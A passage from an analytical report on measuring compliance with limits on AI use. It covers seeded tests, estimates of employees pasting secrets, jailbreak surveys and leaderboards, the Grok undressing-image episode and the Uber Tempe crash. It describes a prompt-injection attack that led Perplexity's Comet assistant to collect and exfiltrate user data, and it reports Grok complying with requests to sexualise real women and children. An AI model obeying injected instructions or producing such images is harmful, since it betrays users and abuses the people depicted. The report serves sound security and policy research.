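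ICML used the same test to measure compliance and to punish people, so it needed a stronger justification. It had one for most of the reviewers it caught, who had accepted the ban and could have known the penalty. The organisers had also announced in December that they planned to use automated tools to detect language models. The justification is weaker for co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the policy may lose every submission on which they are an author, regardless of merit. A student could therefore lose a paper because a senior co-author broke the policy in a review the student never saw.

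Punishment also makes the next measurement harder, because people learn how their colleagues were caught. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey already considered the hidden text obsolete, since both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

An employer that mainly wants to know how often people comply can avoid most of these problems. It can tell staff that it runs tests without saying when, plant only harmless things, report results by team instead of by name, and explain the test afterwards to the people who took it. If it wants to punish people, it should say so beforehand and let them contest the result.

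Bystanders need more protection because they haven't agreed to anything. A company that tests self-driving cars can count how often pedestrians step into the road, but it shouldn't tempt them to do it.

### A protocol for an organisation

The accountant's employer could measure compliance with its ban on pasting secrets as follows.

1. **Define the occasion.** Staff use chatbots 100,000 times a year, but most of those uses don't involve anything secret. Suppose they have a confidential file to hand in 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 are the occasions on which somebody could cross the limit.

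2. **Choose the denominator.** The 500 secrets that staff paste each year amount to 0.5% of all uses, but 10% of the uses that involve a confidential file. The employer should divide by the 5,000, and separately record how many people crossed the limit at least once. To have no more than 20 leaks a year with a filter that misses 30% of secrets, it needs a crossing rate of at most 20 / (5,000 × 0.3), or about 1.3%.

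3. **Seed tests.** The employer adds invented payroll files to 200 ordinary tasks, spread across teams and across busy and quiet months. Each file contains names that appear nowhere else, and software searches outgoing messages for them. Suppose it finds them in 16 cases, or 8%.

4. **Correct for detection.** Testers paste some of the invented names themselves, and the search finds 80% of them. It produces practically no false alarms, so the corrected rate is 8% / 0.8 = 10%. The search can't cover personal phones, so the employer also asks about those in a randomised-response survey.

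5. **Report an upper bound.** With only 200 tests, the observed rate of 8% could really be as high as 12%, which becomes 15% after the correction. The employer should plan for 15%, or about 225 leaks a year. If it improves its safeguards and then finds no crossings, about 280 clean tests would be enough to show that the rate is below 1.3%. It would need about 5,600 clean audits to show the same thing with randomly chosen chatbot uses, because most of those never involve a secret.

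6. **Repeat after each change.** The employer should invent new names for each round, because staff who have found one fake payroll file will tell their colleagues what to look for.

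## Do people keep secrets out of AI assistants?

In spring 2023, Samsung engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT, and the company soon banned generative AI tools from its devices. Security companies and researchers have since published many estimates of how often employees share confidential information with AI tools. The estimates range from 2.6% to 77%, mostly because they measure different things, and the 77% figure is a misreading.

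### What happens to pasted text

Besides storing the accountant's text and letting human reviewers read it, the provider may train a future model on it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many free services say they train on customer data. LayerX, which sells browser security software, says in its *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025) that business accounts typically rule this out. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) predicts that much of this data will one day turn up in a model's answers, but gives no example.

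A ban on pasting secrets can reduce all of these risks, but it does little about assistants that fetch data themselves. Connectors give an assistant direct access to a company's email, documents or code, so the accountant could expose the payroll without pasting anything. Connectors were still rare in LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), which found that 0.16% of employees used them, but those employees had connected an average of 4.5 applications each.

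Outsiders can exploit this kind of access. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, that LayerX's researchers analysed. The attacker gets a user to click a link that contains instructions for the browser's assistant. The assistant then collects the user's private information, disguises it to get past security checks, and sends it to the attacker's server.

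### What people admit

In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), 43% of workers said they had shared sensitive work information with an AI tool without their employer's knowledge. They most often named internal documents (50%), client data (44%) and financial data (42%), according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. CybSafe, which sells software for managing employees' security behaviour, runs the survey each year with the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit.

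That headline is a little too broad. ASIS International reports a sample of 6,500 people and CybSafe reports 7,000, but CybSafe lists only 2,521 respondents for this question. Those were probably the people who used AI at work. If so, the 43% is about 1,080 people, or 15% of everyone surveyed.

The figure fell from 38% of employees who use AI for work in the 2024 survey to 32% in the latest edition, National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026). That could be real progress. The latest survey covered five countries instead of seven, but this doesn't obviously explain the drop, because India, which had the highest rate in 2025 at 55%, was still included and probably makes up more of the smaller sample.

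An employee who answers yes hasn't necessarily crossed a limit, because the survey question is about whether the employer knew, not whether the employer had forbidden it. In 2026, 43% of respondents said their employer hadn't clearly explained what they could share. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports a similar lack of guidance among office workers in Canada.

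In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne and KPMG study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), 44% of employees admitted using AI against company policy. That figure covers every kind of breach, so the share who leaked secrets must be lower. In Australia, 48% of employees who use AI admitted a breach, according to Melbourne Business School, although only 30% of employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Some of those who admitted a breach were probably thinking of older rules, such as a general duty of confidentiality.

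### What the logs record

Harmonic Security sells a browser extension that checks what employees send to AI tools and can block it. Its report *22% of All Files and 4.37% of Prompts Submitted to GenAI tools* analyses a million prompts and 20,000 files that its customers' staff submitted between April and June 2025. Sensitive information appeared in 4.37% of the prompts and 22% of the files, including source code, passwords, merger documents, customer records and internal financial data.

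Harmonic's other figures don't form a clear trend. Its previous study found sensitive data in 8.5% of prompts, and it found 2.6% across 22.4 million prompts for the whole of 2025. But the 2.6% covers only six AI tools, while the 4.37% covers 300. Over the same period, the share of files containing sensitive data rose, to 26.4% in the third quarter, according to CIO Influence's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data*.

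Harmonic's announcement gives no error rate for its detector either, so readers can't correct the figures for false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, more than a fifth of the 43,700 prompts it flagged would be false alarms.

LayerX's 2026 report found sensitive data in 6.48% of conversations, which average about five prompts each. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) gives a far higher figure, 39.7% of all interactions with AI tools at 222 companies. Cyberhaven, which also sells data protection, counts anything its customers have labelled sensitive. It excludes customers who label everything sensitive, but a company that labels every sales document will still add many harmless pastes to the total.

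*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) is an academic log study by researchers with no product to sell. It analysed 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared through links. An automated detector found private data in 8% of them. Most of that data identified or located the users themselves, so the study provides little evidence about company secrets. The sample may also miss the most sensitive conversations, because people may avoid sharing them.

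Mollaeefar and colleagues found that in longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. They suggest that users gradually stop thinking about privacy. If that is right, an employer's warning at login comes too early.

| Source | Result | Share of what? | What counts as sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybSafe, 2025 | 43% | Workers who answered, ever | Whatever the worker thinks is sensitive |
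| National Cybersecurity Alliance, 2026 | 32% | People who use AI at work | Whatever the worker thinks is sensitive |
| Harmonic Security, 2025 | 4.37% | Prompts | Code, passwords, business plans, personal and financial records |
| Harmonic Security, 2025 | 22% | Uploaded files | Code, passwords, business plans, personal and financial records |
| LayerX, 2026 | 6.48% | Conversations | Personal, financial and IT data |
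| Cyberhaven, 2026 | 39.7% | Interactions with AI tools | Anything the customer labels sensitive |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues, 2026 | 8% | Conversations shared by link | Private data, mostly about the user |

### Why the figures differ

Many of these figures are compatible, because many people can end up disclosing sensitive data even if only a small share of conversations contain any. The median employee in LayerX's data had 12 conversations. If each had a 6.48% chance of containing sensitive data, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − 0.0648)^12, or 55%. An employee among the top 5% of users, with 144 conversations or more, would be almost certain to disclose something. The true share of people would be lower, because the risk varies from person to person (a payroll clerk handles more secrets than a receptionist), and it could easily be close to the 32% or 43% who admit it.

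Files contain sensitive information more often than prompts do, partly because they hold more text. An accountant's spreadsheet, for example, may have a second tab, while a prompt may be only one question.

Harmonic, LayerX and Cyberhaven, the companies behind most of the logs, also have a commercial reason to find a large problem, because they sell protection against the leaks they count. Their samples may still understate the problem at companies without such protection. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* points out that every organisation in Harmonic's sample had already installed its product.

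None of the logs gives a compliance rate, which would require counting how often employees had a secret at hand and left it out. If 4% of a company's prompts contain secrets, its staff may be holding back nine secrets for every one they paste, or none. A seeded test could show which is true.

### The 77% headline

The most alarming figure reported is that 77% of employees share company secrets with ChatGPT. Underhill (2025) attributed it to LayerX in *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*, and People Matters ran nearly the same headline, *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT*.

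LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* states that 77% of employees paste data into generative AI tools. The data could be anything, including a public web page that somebody wants summarised. The 77% must refer to AI users rather than all employees, because LayerX found that only 45% of employees used AI. A news story excerpted in Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT* also gives the figure as 77% of AI users.

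So about 35% of employees (0.77 × 0.45) pasted anything at all. LayerX reports that 22% of those who paste include personal or payment card data, which would be about 8% of all employees. That 8% is uncertain, because the 22% may be a share of pastes instead of people. It is close to another LayerX figure that does count pastes: of the 14 pastes a day that employees make from personal accounts, at least 3, or about 21%, contain sensitive data.

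The articles don't support their headlines. Both describe the 77% as ChatGPT's share of all AI chatbot use, and both put the share of employees who paste anything at about 18%. Both figures come from LayerX's earlier 2025 report, where 77% happened to appear with a different meaning. The error has since spread to the OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. According to its AI-generated summary, 77% of employees paste "sensitive company data".

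### Passwords and keys in coding tools

Programmers handle API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to get into another. Leaking a company's key does more damage than leaking most secrets, because anyone who obtains it can use the company's systems. It is easier to remedy than a leaked salary, though, because the company can cancel the key once it knows about the leak.

Keys make up a small part of what people paste. In LayerX's 2026 data, 0.94% of conversations contained IT or security data, which includes keys but also less dangerous data such as network addresses. Mollaeefar and colleagues found passwords, access tokens or similar data in about 3% of the risky conversations they collected, or roughly one in 400 of all the conversations. Code was the largest category in Harmonic's figures for 2025, at 30% of exposures, and a programmer who pastes a configuration file to find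 a bug may not notice the database password in it.

Coding agents create more ways for keys to leak because they can read project files that the programmer never pasted. Cyberhaven found that the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from about 20% to 49.5% during 2025. According to Akamai, LayerX's researchers showed in 2026 that Cursor, a popular coding assistant, kept keys in a local database that a malicious extension could read and copy to an attacker. Programmers could lose their keys this way even if they followed every rule about pasting.

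### What blocking and redaction achieve

Harmonic's chief executive, Alastair Paterson, said that the company's software stopped all the sensitive data in its 2025 sample from leaving customers' systems. If so, the 4.37% figure is for attempted leaks. His claim covers only secrets that the software recognised, in browsers where the customer had installed it. Paterson claimed less for the previous study, saying that organisations had managed most cases by blocking the request or warning the user.

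Warning a user offers much less protection than blocking the message, since the user can click past a warning. LayerX's product can only record what happens, warn the user, block the message unless the user gives a reason, or block it outright. Depending on the setting, an employer that has bought blocking software may have a technical limit or may still be relying on employees to follow a rule.

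Exceptions also weaken blocking. Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, got permission to use ChatGPT while the agency prohibited it for other employees. He then reportedly uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only", according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. This set off several automated warnings, and the Department of Homeland Security investigated whether the uploads had done any harm.

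Redaction on the device is less disruptive than blocking. Software on the accountant's computer replaces each name with a code before the text leaves the machine, and can put the names back into the answer. She gets help with the spreadsheet without using any of her limited effort for security to edit it.

How much redaction could help depends on what kinds of sensitive data people share, and reports differ on this. In LayerX's 2026 report, at least 70% of the sensitive conversations contained personal data and nothing else LayerX counted as sensitive. Names, email addresses and phone numbers are fairly easy to replace. In Harmonic's figures for 2025, however, code, legal discussions and merger plans made up 65% of exposures. Redaction helps much less with these, because a programmer can't get help with code that the software has removed. LayerX's figures may also overstate how much redaction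 could help, because personal data is easy to detect and its detector may miss other kinds.

### Company accounts and bans

Pasting confidential data into an AI assistant does less harm through an approved company account, because the provider typically agrees not to train on the data. The employer may also permit it. Only 17% of the exposures that Harmonic recorded in 2025 went through personal or free accounts, and SecurityBrief UK reports that most went through tools the employer had provided. If those employers allowed confidential data in those tools, many of the recorded exposures broke no rule.

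Staff don't always know which kind of account they have. In LayerX's 2026 data, 53% of conversations took place under a company identity, but 14% of those ran on a personal licence, so the provider could still train on them. Only about 45% of all conversations had both a company identity and a company licence. An employee who logs in with a work email address could reasonably think she is using the company's account. This is a mistake in Reason's sense, and an employer can prevent it by requiring staff to use the company's own login system.

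Good approved tools seem to draw people away from personal accounts. Employees used a company identity for 91% of their conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy along with their office software, compared with 38% for ChatGPT. In LayerX's reports, the share of AI use through personal accounts fell from 72% in early 2025 to 47% in 2026. But the 2025 figure counts requests and the 2026 figure counts conversations, and LayerX's customers may have changed. Cyberhaven puts the personal share of ChatGPT use at 32%, about half of LayerX's 62%, so these figures depend heavily on which companies are studied.

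There is less evidence that bans push people towards unauthorised tools. SC Media's *WatchGuard report highlights employee behavior risks for SMBs* (2026) cites a study by WatchGuard, another security vendor, which found that 64% of employees use unauthorised AI tools. That figure doesn't separate employees whose company had banned AI from those whose company had never approved any. The blind and low-vision software professionals who turned to their own laptops are evidence that bans have this effect on some people, but they don't show how common it is.

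A company could test whether banning chatbots changes how much staff use them on personal devices by introducing the ban in a random half of its departments and comparing the two halves with an anonymous survey. It can't tell from its own network logs, because they don't cover personal phones.

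## Do people respect the limits on what a model will do?

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain say they have tried to get past a refusal, mostly for reasons that sound harmless. These users knew about the limit because the chatbot had just declined, whereas someone who pastes a secret into a chatbot may not know that a rule forbids it.

### How many people try

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They screened 3,270 people, a nearly representative sample by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 35.7% used a chatbot at least once a week. They excluded people who rushed, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906 regular users.

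The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the respondent had tried to get the refused output anyway. Of the 906 regular users, 231 (25%) had tried, about half of them more than once. The 231 are 28% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals.

Neither figure is a compliance rate, because most respondents had never been refused anything by a chatbot. Only 351 said they had, and the 231 are about two thirds of those. So only about a third of the people who had been refused had always respected refusals. The share of refusals that people respected could be much higher.

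Grosse and Ebert also define a jailbreak broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Both attempts fit the definition, though most developers would not want to punish either of them.

Respondents could give several motives, and they named three about equally often: exploring the chatbot's boundaries (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). The survey can't show how many meant harm, because it didn't list harm as a motive, and few people would have chosen it if it had. Men and people who considered themselves good with chatbots were overrepresented among the jailbreakers, but no characteristic reliably predicted who would try.

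In the same survey, 29% of the 601 people who used chatbots at work said they never entered sensitive information, 22% said they always edited it out, and 19% said they never edited it out. People were less careful in their leisure time, when 26% said they never edited it out and 13% said they always did. At least 92% said they never shared passwords, bank details or passport numbers at work. But 54% of all respondents didn't know that providers could train models on their chats, and 76% weren't sure whether they could opt out.

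In the survey, 24% said they had given a chatbot access to another program at work, such as a calendar or email. LayerX found only 0.16% of employees using connectors, but the survey covered only regular users, and some of them may have been thinking of an assistant built into their office software.

### What the attempts look like

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied what people typed, rather than what they remembered, in 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Some conversations came from ordinary chatbot users, and others from events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants may have been trying to break the models.

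Creo and colleagues used software to score each message for toxicity. They counted a jailbreak attempt as failed if only the user's messages were toxic, and as successful if the chatbot's were too. About 5% of the conversations counted as attempts, and about a third of those as successes. These figures don't give a jailbreak rate, because the method counts a user who swears at a chatbot as a jailbreaker but may miss one who politely asks for help with a poison.

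The study's main finding is that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats. It compared them on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Of 36 comparisons between the types of conversation, only three showed even a small difference. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity puts a practical limit on jailbreaks. That may be too optimistic, because the measures describe the text rather than the idea behind it, and a clever jailbreak can be short and plainly worded.

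Creo and colleagues also looked for changes over time in the one collection that covered a long enough period. Users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023. A randomly chosen reply from after the change would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. They attribute the drop to updates of the underlying OpenAI models. This evidence is old and comes from a single service, but it favours technical limits, because the replies improved even though users' messages did not.

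### Why a low rate is little comfort

A survey of 906 people provides almost no information about the rare user who wants to cause a disaster. If one regular user in 100,000 had such plans, a sample of that size would have less than a 1% chance of including one. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. People like this have a reason to keep trying after a curious user has lost interest, and they don't need to devise their own jailbreak if someone else has published a universal one.

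Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but researchers often have no good way to tell them. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Most of these routes required researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic had opened a less restrictive one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

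Testing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and the legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A ban on jailbreaking could therefore discourage careful researchers from looking for weaknesses or reporting them, but criminals would ignore it. A developer that relies on such a ban should at least exempt people who report what they find.

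### How well leading models resist

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of their developers, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models. The researchers split known jailbreaks into components and recombined them, 1,000 times at random and 500 times with expert guidance. They tested the combinations on requests for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons and with cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas, and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one by random search.

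| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, points out that someone refused by one model will probably try another. The components of some of the successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

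The zeros in the bottom rows don't rule out successful attacks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out the more elaborate automated attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They also report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged, narrower jailbreak. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

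The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers more systems over a longer period. The institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

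That improvement was confined to the best-defended models and topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't noticeably safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most. Models with published weights are especially hard to protect, partly because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

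All such figures depend on how a study decides whether an attack has succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three models and scored the replies in several ways. One kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the replies for keywords, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the replies were harmful. The rates can differ because a reply can avoid the usual words of refusal and still be useless to an attacker. Success rates from different studies therefore may not be comparable.

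### What filters add and what they cost

Much of the improvement came from adding layers around the model, such as filters that read the user's request, the model's reply or both, and can block the exchange even if the model would answer. The UK AI Security Institute credits these filters and monitoring, along with better training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues recommend using several filters so that the system stays safe if one fails, just as aircraft designers want a plane to land safely with one engine out. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently.

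The most obvious drawback of a filter is that it also blocks harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them come from people trying to cause serious harm. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the others will stop 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

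Some of those people will try again, like the respondent whose chatbot had misunderstood them. If a third of them rephrase their request, the developer will see over 3,000 harmless attempts a day to get around the filter, along with at most a thousand serious ones. False refusals therefore make real attackers harder to spot, and banning everyone who persists would mostly punish innocent users.

The number of harmless requests a filter blocks depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute says misuse may be easier to prevent in areas where few people have a good reason to ask for help. Few people need instructions for spreading a pathogen, for example, whereas many need a convincing email that asks for a password reset. This may be one reason developers have guarded against misuse better in biology than in other areas.

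Filters also use computing power on every exchange, including the millions that nobody needs to check. If a single filter adds 10% to the computation for each answer, a developer can avoid most of that by checking in two stages. If a small filter that adds 1% checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5% to a large filter that adds 20%, together they add only 2% on average. But the large filter can't catch anything that the small one misses.

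Some attacks still get past filters. A filter built to catch requests about biology may not catch requests about other subjects, and a model can become easier to attack if its developer makes it more capable without improving the filter to match. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Filters haven't made any system secure, but they have made attacks slower and more expensive, which gives developers time to notice them.

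### Sexualised images made with Grok

The largest recent case of people crossing a limit on a model involved very little jailbreaking. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, can ask Grok's public account to alter a photo and post the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

X's rules prohibited this, and the company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. But Grok mostly did as users asked. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) blamed a lack of guardrails, and the Paris nonprofit later noted that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because simple requests worked. xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, according to TechSpot. Because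 Grok usually didn't refuse, a survey that asks about refusals first, like Grosse and Ebert's, would have missed nearly all of this misuse.

#### How many images

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Interest rose sharply after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, with some checks by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

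The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, and from that estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could easily be 19,000 or 28,000.

A third estimate supports the lower total. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. At that rate, Grok would have posted about 1.4 million in nine days.

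None of these counts measures how many of the people pictured had consented, and some users may have altered photos of themselves. But consent was probably rare, because AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to someone else's post.

#### A warning first, then technical limits

On 2 or 3 January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. That was a chatbot's post, and the company's own response was different. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", which include permanent suspension. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement announced no change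 to Grok. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The warning was poorly suited to the problem. Users were making roughly 200,000 sexualised images a day, by the lower of the two main estimates, so each user had little reason to expect a penalty. The warning also covered only illegal content, and the law on such images differs between countries. Because Grok posted its images publicly, a suspension came too late to protect the person pictured.

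On 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Paying users are easier to identify, so the restriction was partly a way to make penalties more credible. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

X added technical limits on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had taken "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. According to DW, the company also blocked users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal.

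AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images on X around New Year and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign of new safeguards, but X announced its block only on the 14th, so some of the drop may have come from the restriction to paying users or from unannounced changes.

The limits had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website had no such restrictions, and AI Forensics found that they produced far more explicit images than X did.

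In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then ran something close to a seeded test by asking Grok for sexualised images of people, often adding that the person didn't consent. According to Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests, so it is evidently possible to build a model that refuses them.

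In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the magazine WIRED had found explicit fake images of well-known women still hosted on Grok's platform. xAI removed the images WIRED had identified. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it was still gathering evidence and hadn't yet decided whether X had broken the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

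## Do people stay out of restricted zones?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing illegally, away from any crosswalk, and Uber had designed the car's software largely as if pedestrians wouldn't do that. Designers similarly assume that factory workers will leave machine guards in place and that drone pilots will keep away from airports.

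### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It could have stopped in roughly 40 metres without exceeding the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, but its software didn't predict that she would be fully in its path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

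The software predicted where an object would go from the type of object and its past movement. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's movement and started again. It reclassified the woman many times:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
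|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
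| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, and to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross mid-block, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian while tracking them.

After the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was also meant to give the operator, an employee in the driver's seat, time to take over, but the car didn't alert her until the second was up. By then the car couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at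 about 39 mph.

The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her.

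The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's transport department hadn't sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

The assumption about pedestrians was a separate mistake from the operator's inattention. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so even if a pedestrian crossed like this on only one trip in 10,000, it would have happened about five times. If operators looked down as often as this one did, a pedestrian who stepped out at a random moment had roughly a one in three chance of meeting a car whose operator wasn't watching the road.

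A technical limit, the Volvo's own emergency braking, might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it.

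### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Nobody can design a car that is safe whatever other people do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) pointed out that a car surrounded by traffic can do nothing to stop the other cars from hitting it. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They proposed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for keeping a distance and responding to danger.

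If every road user followed these rules, there would be no collisions, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". Because people don't always follow them, RSS is meant to ensure only that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

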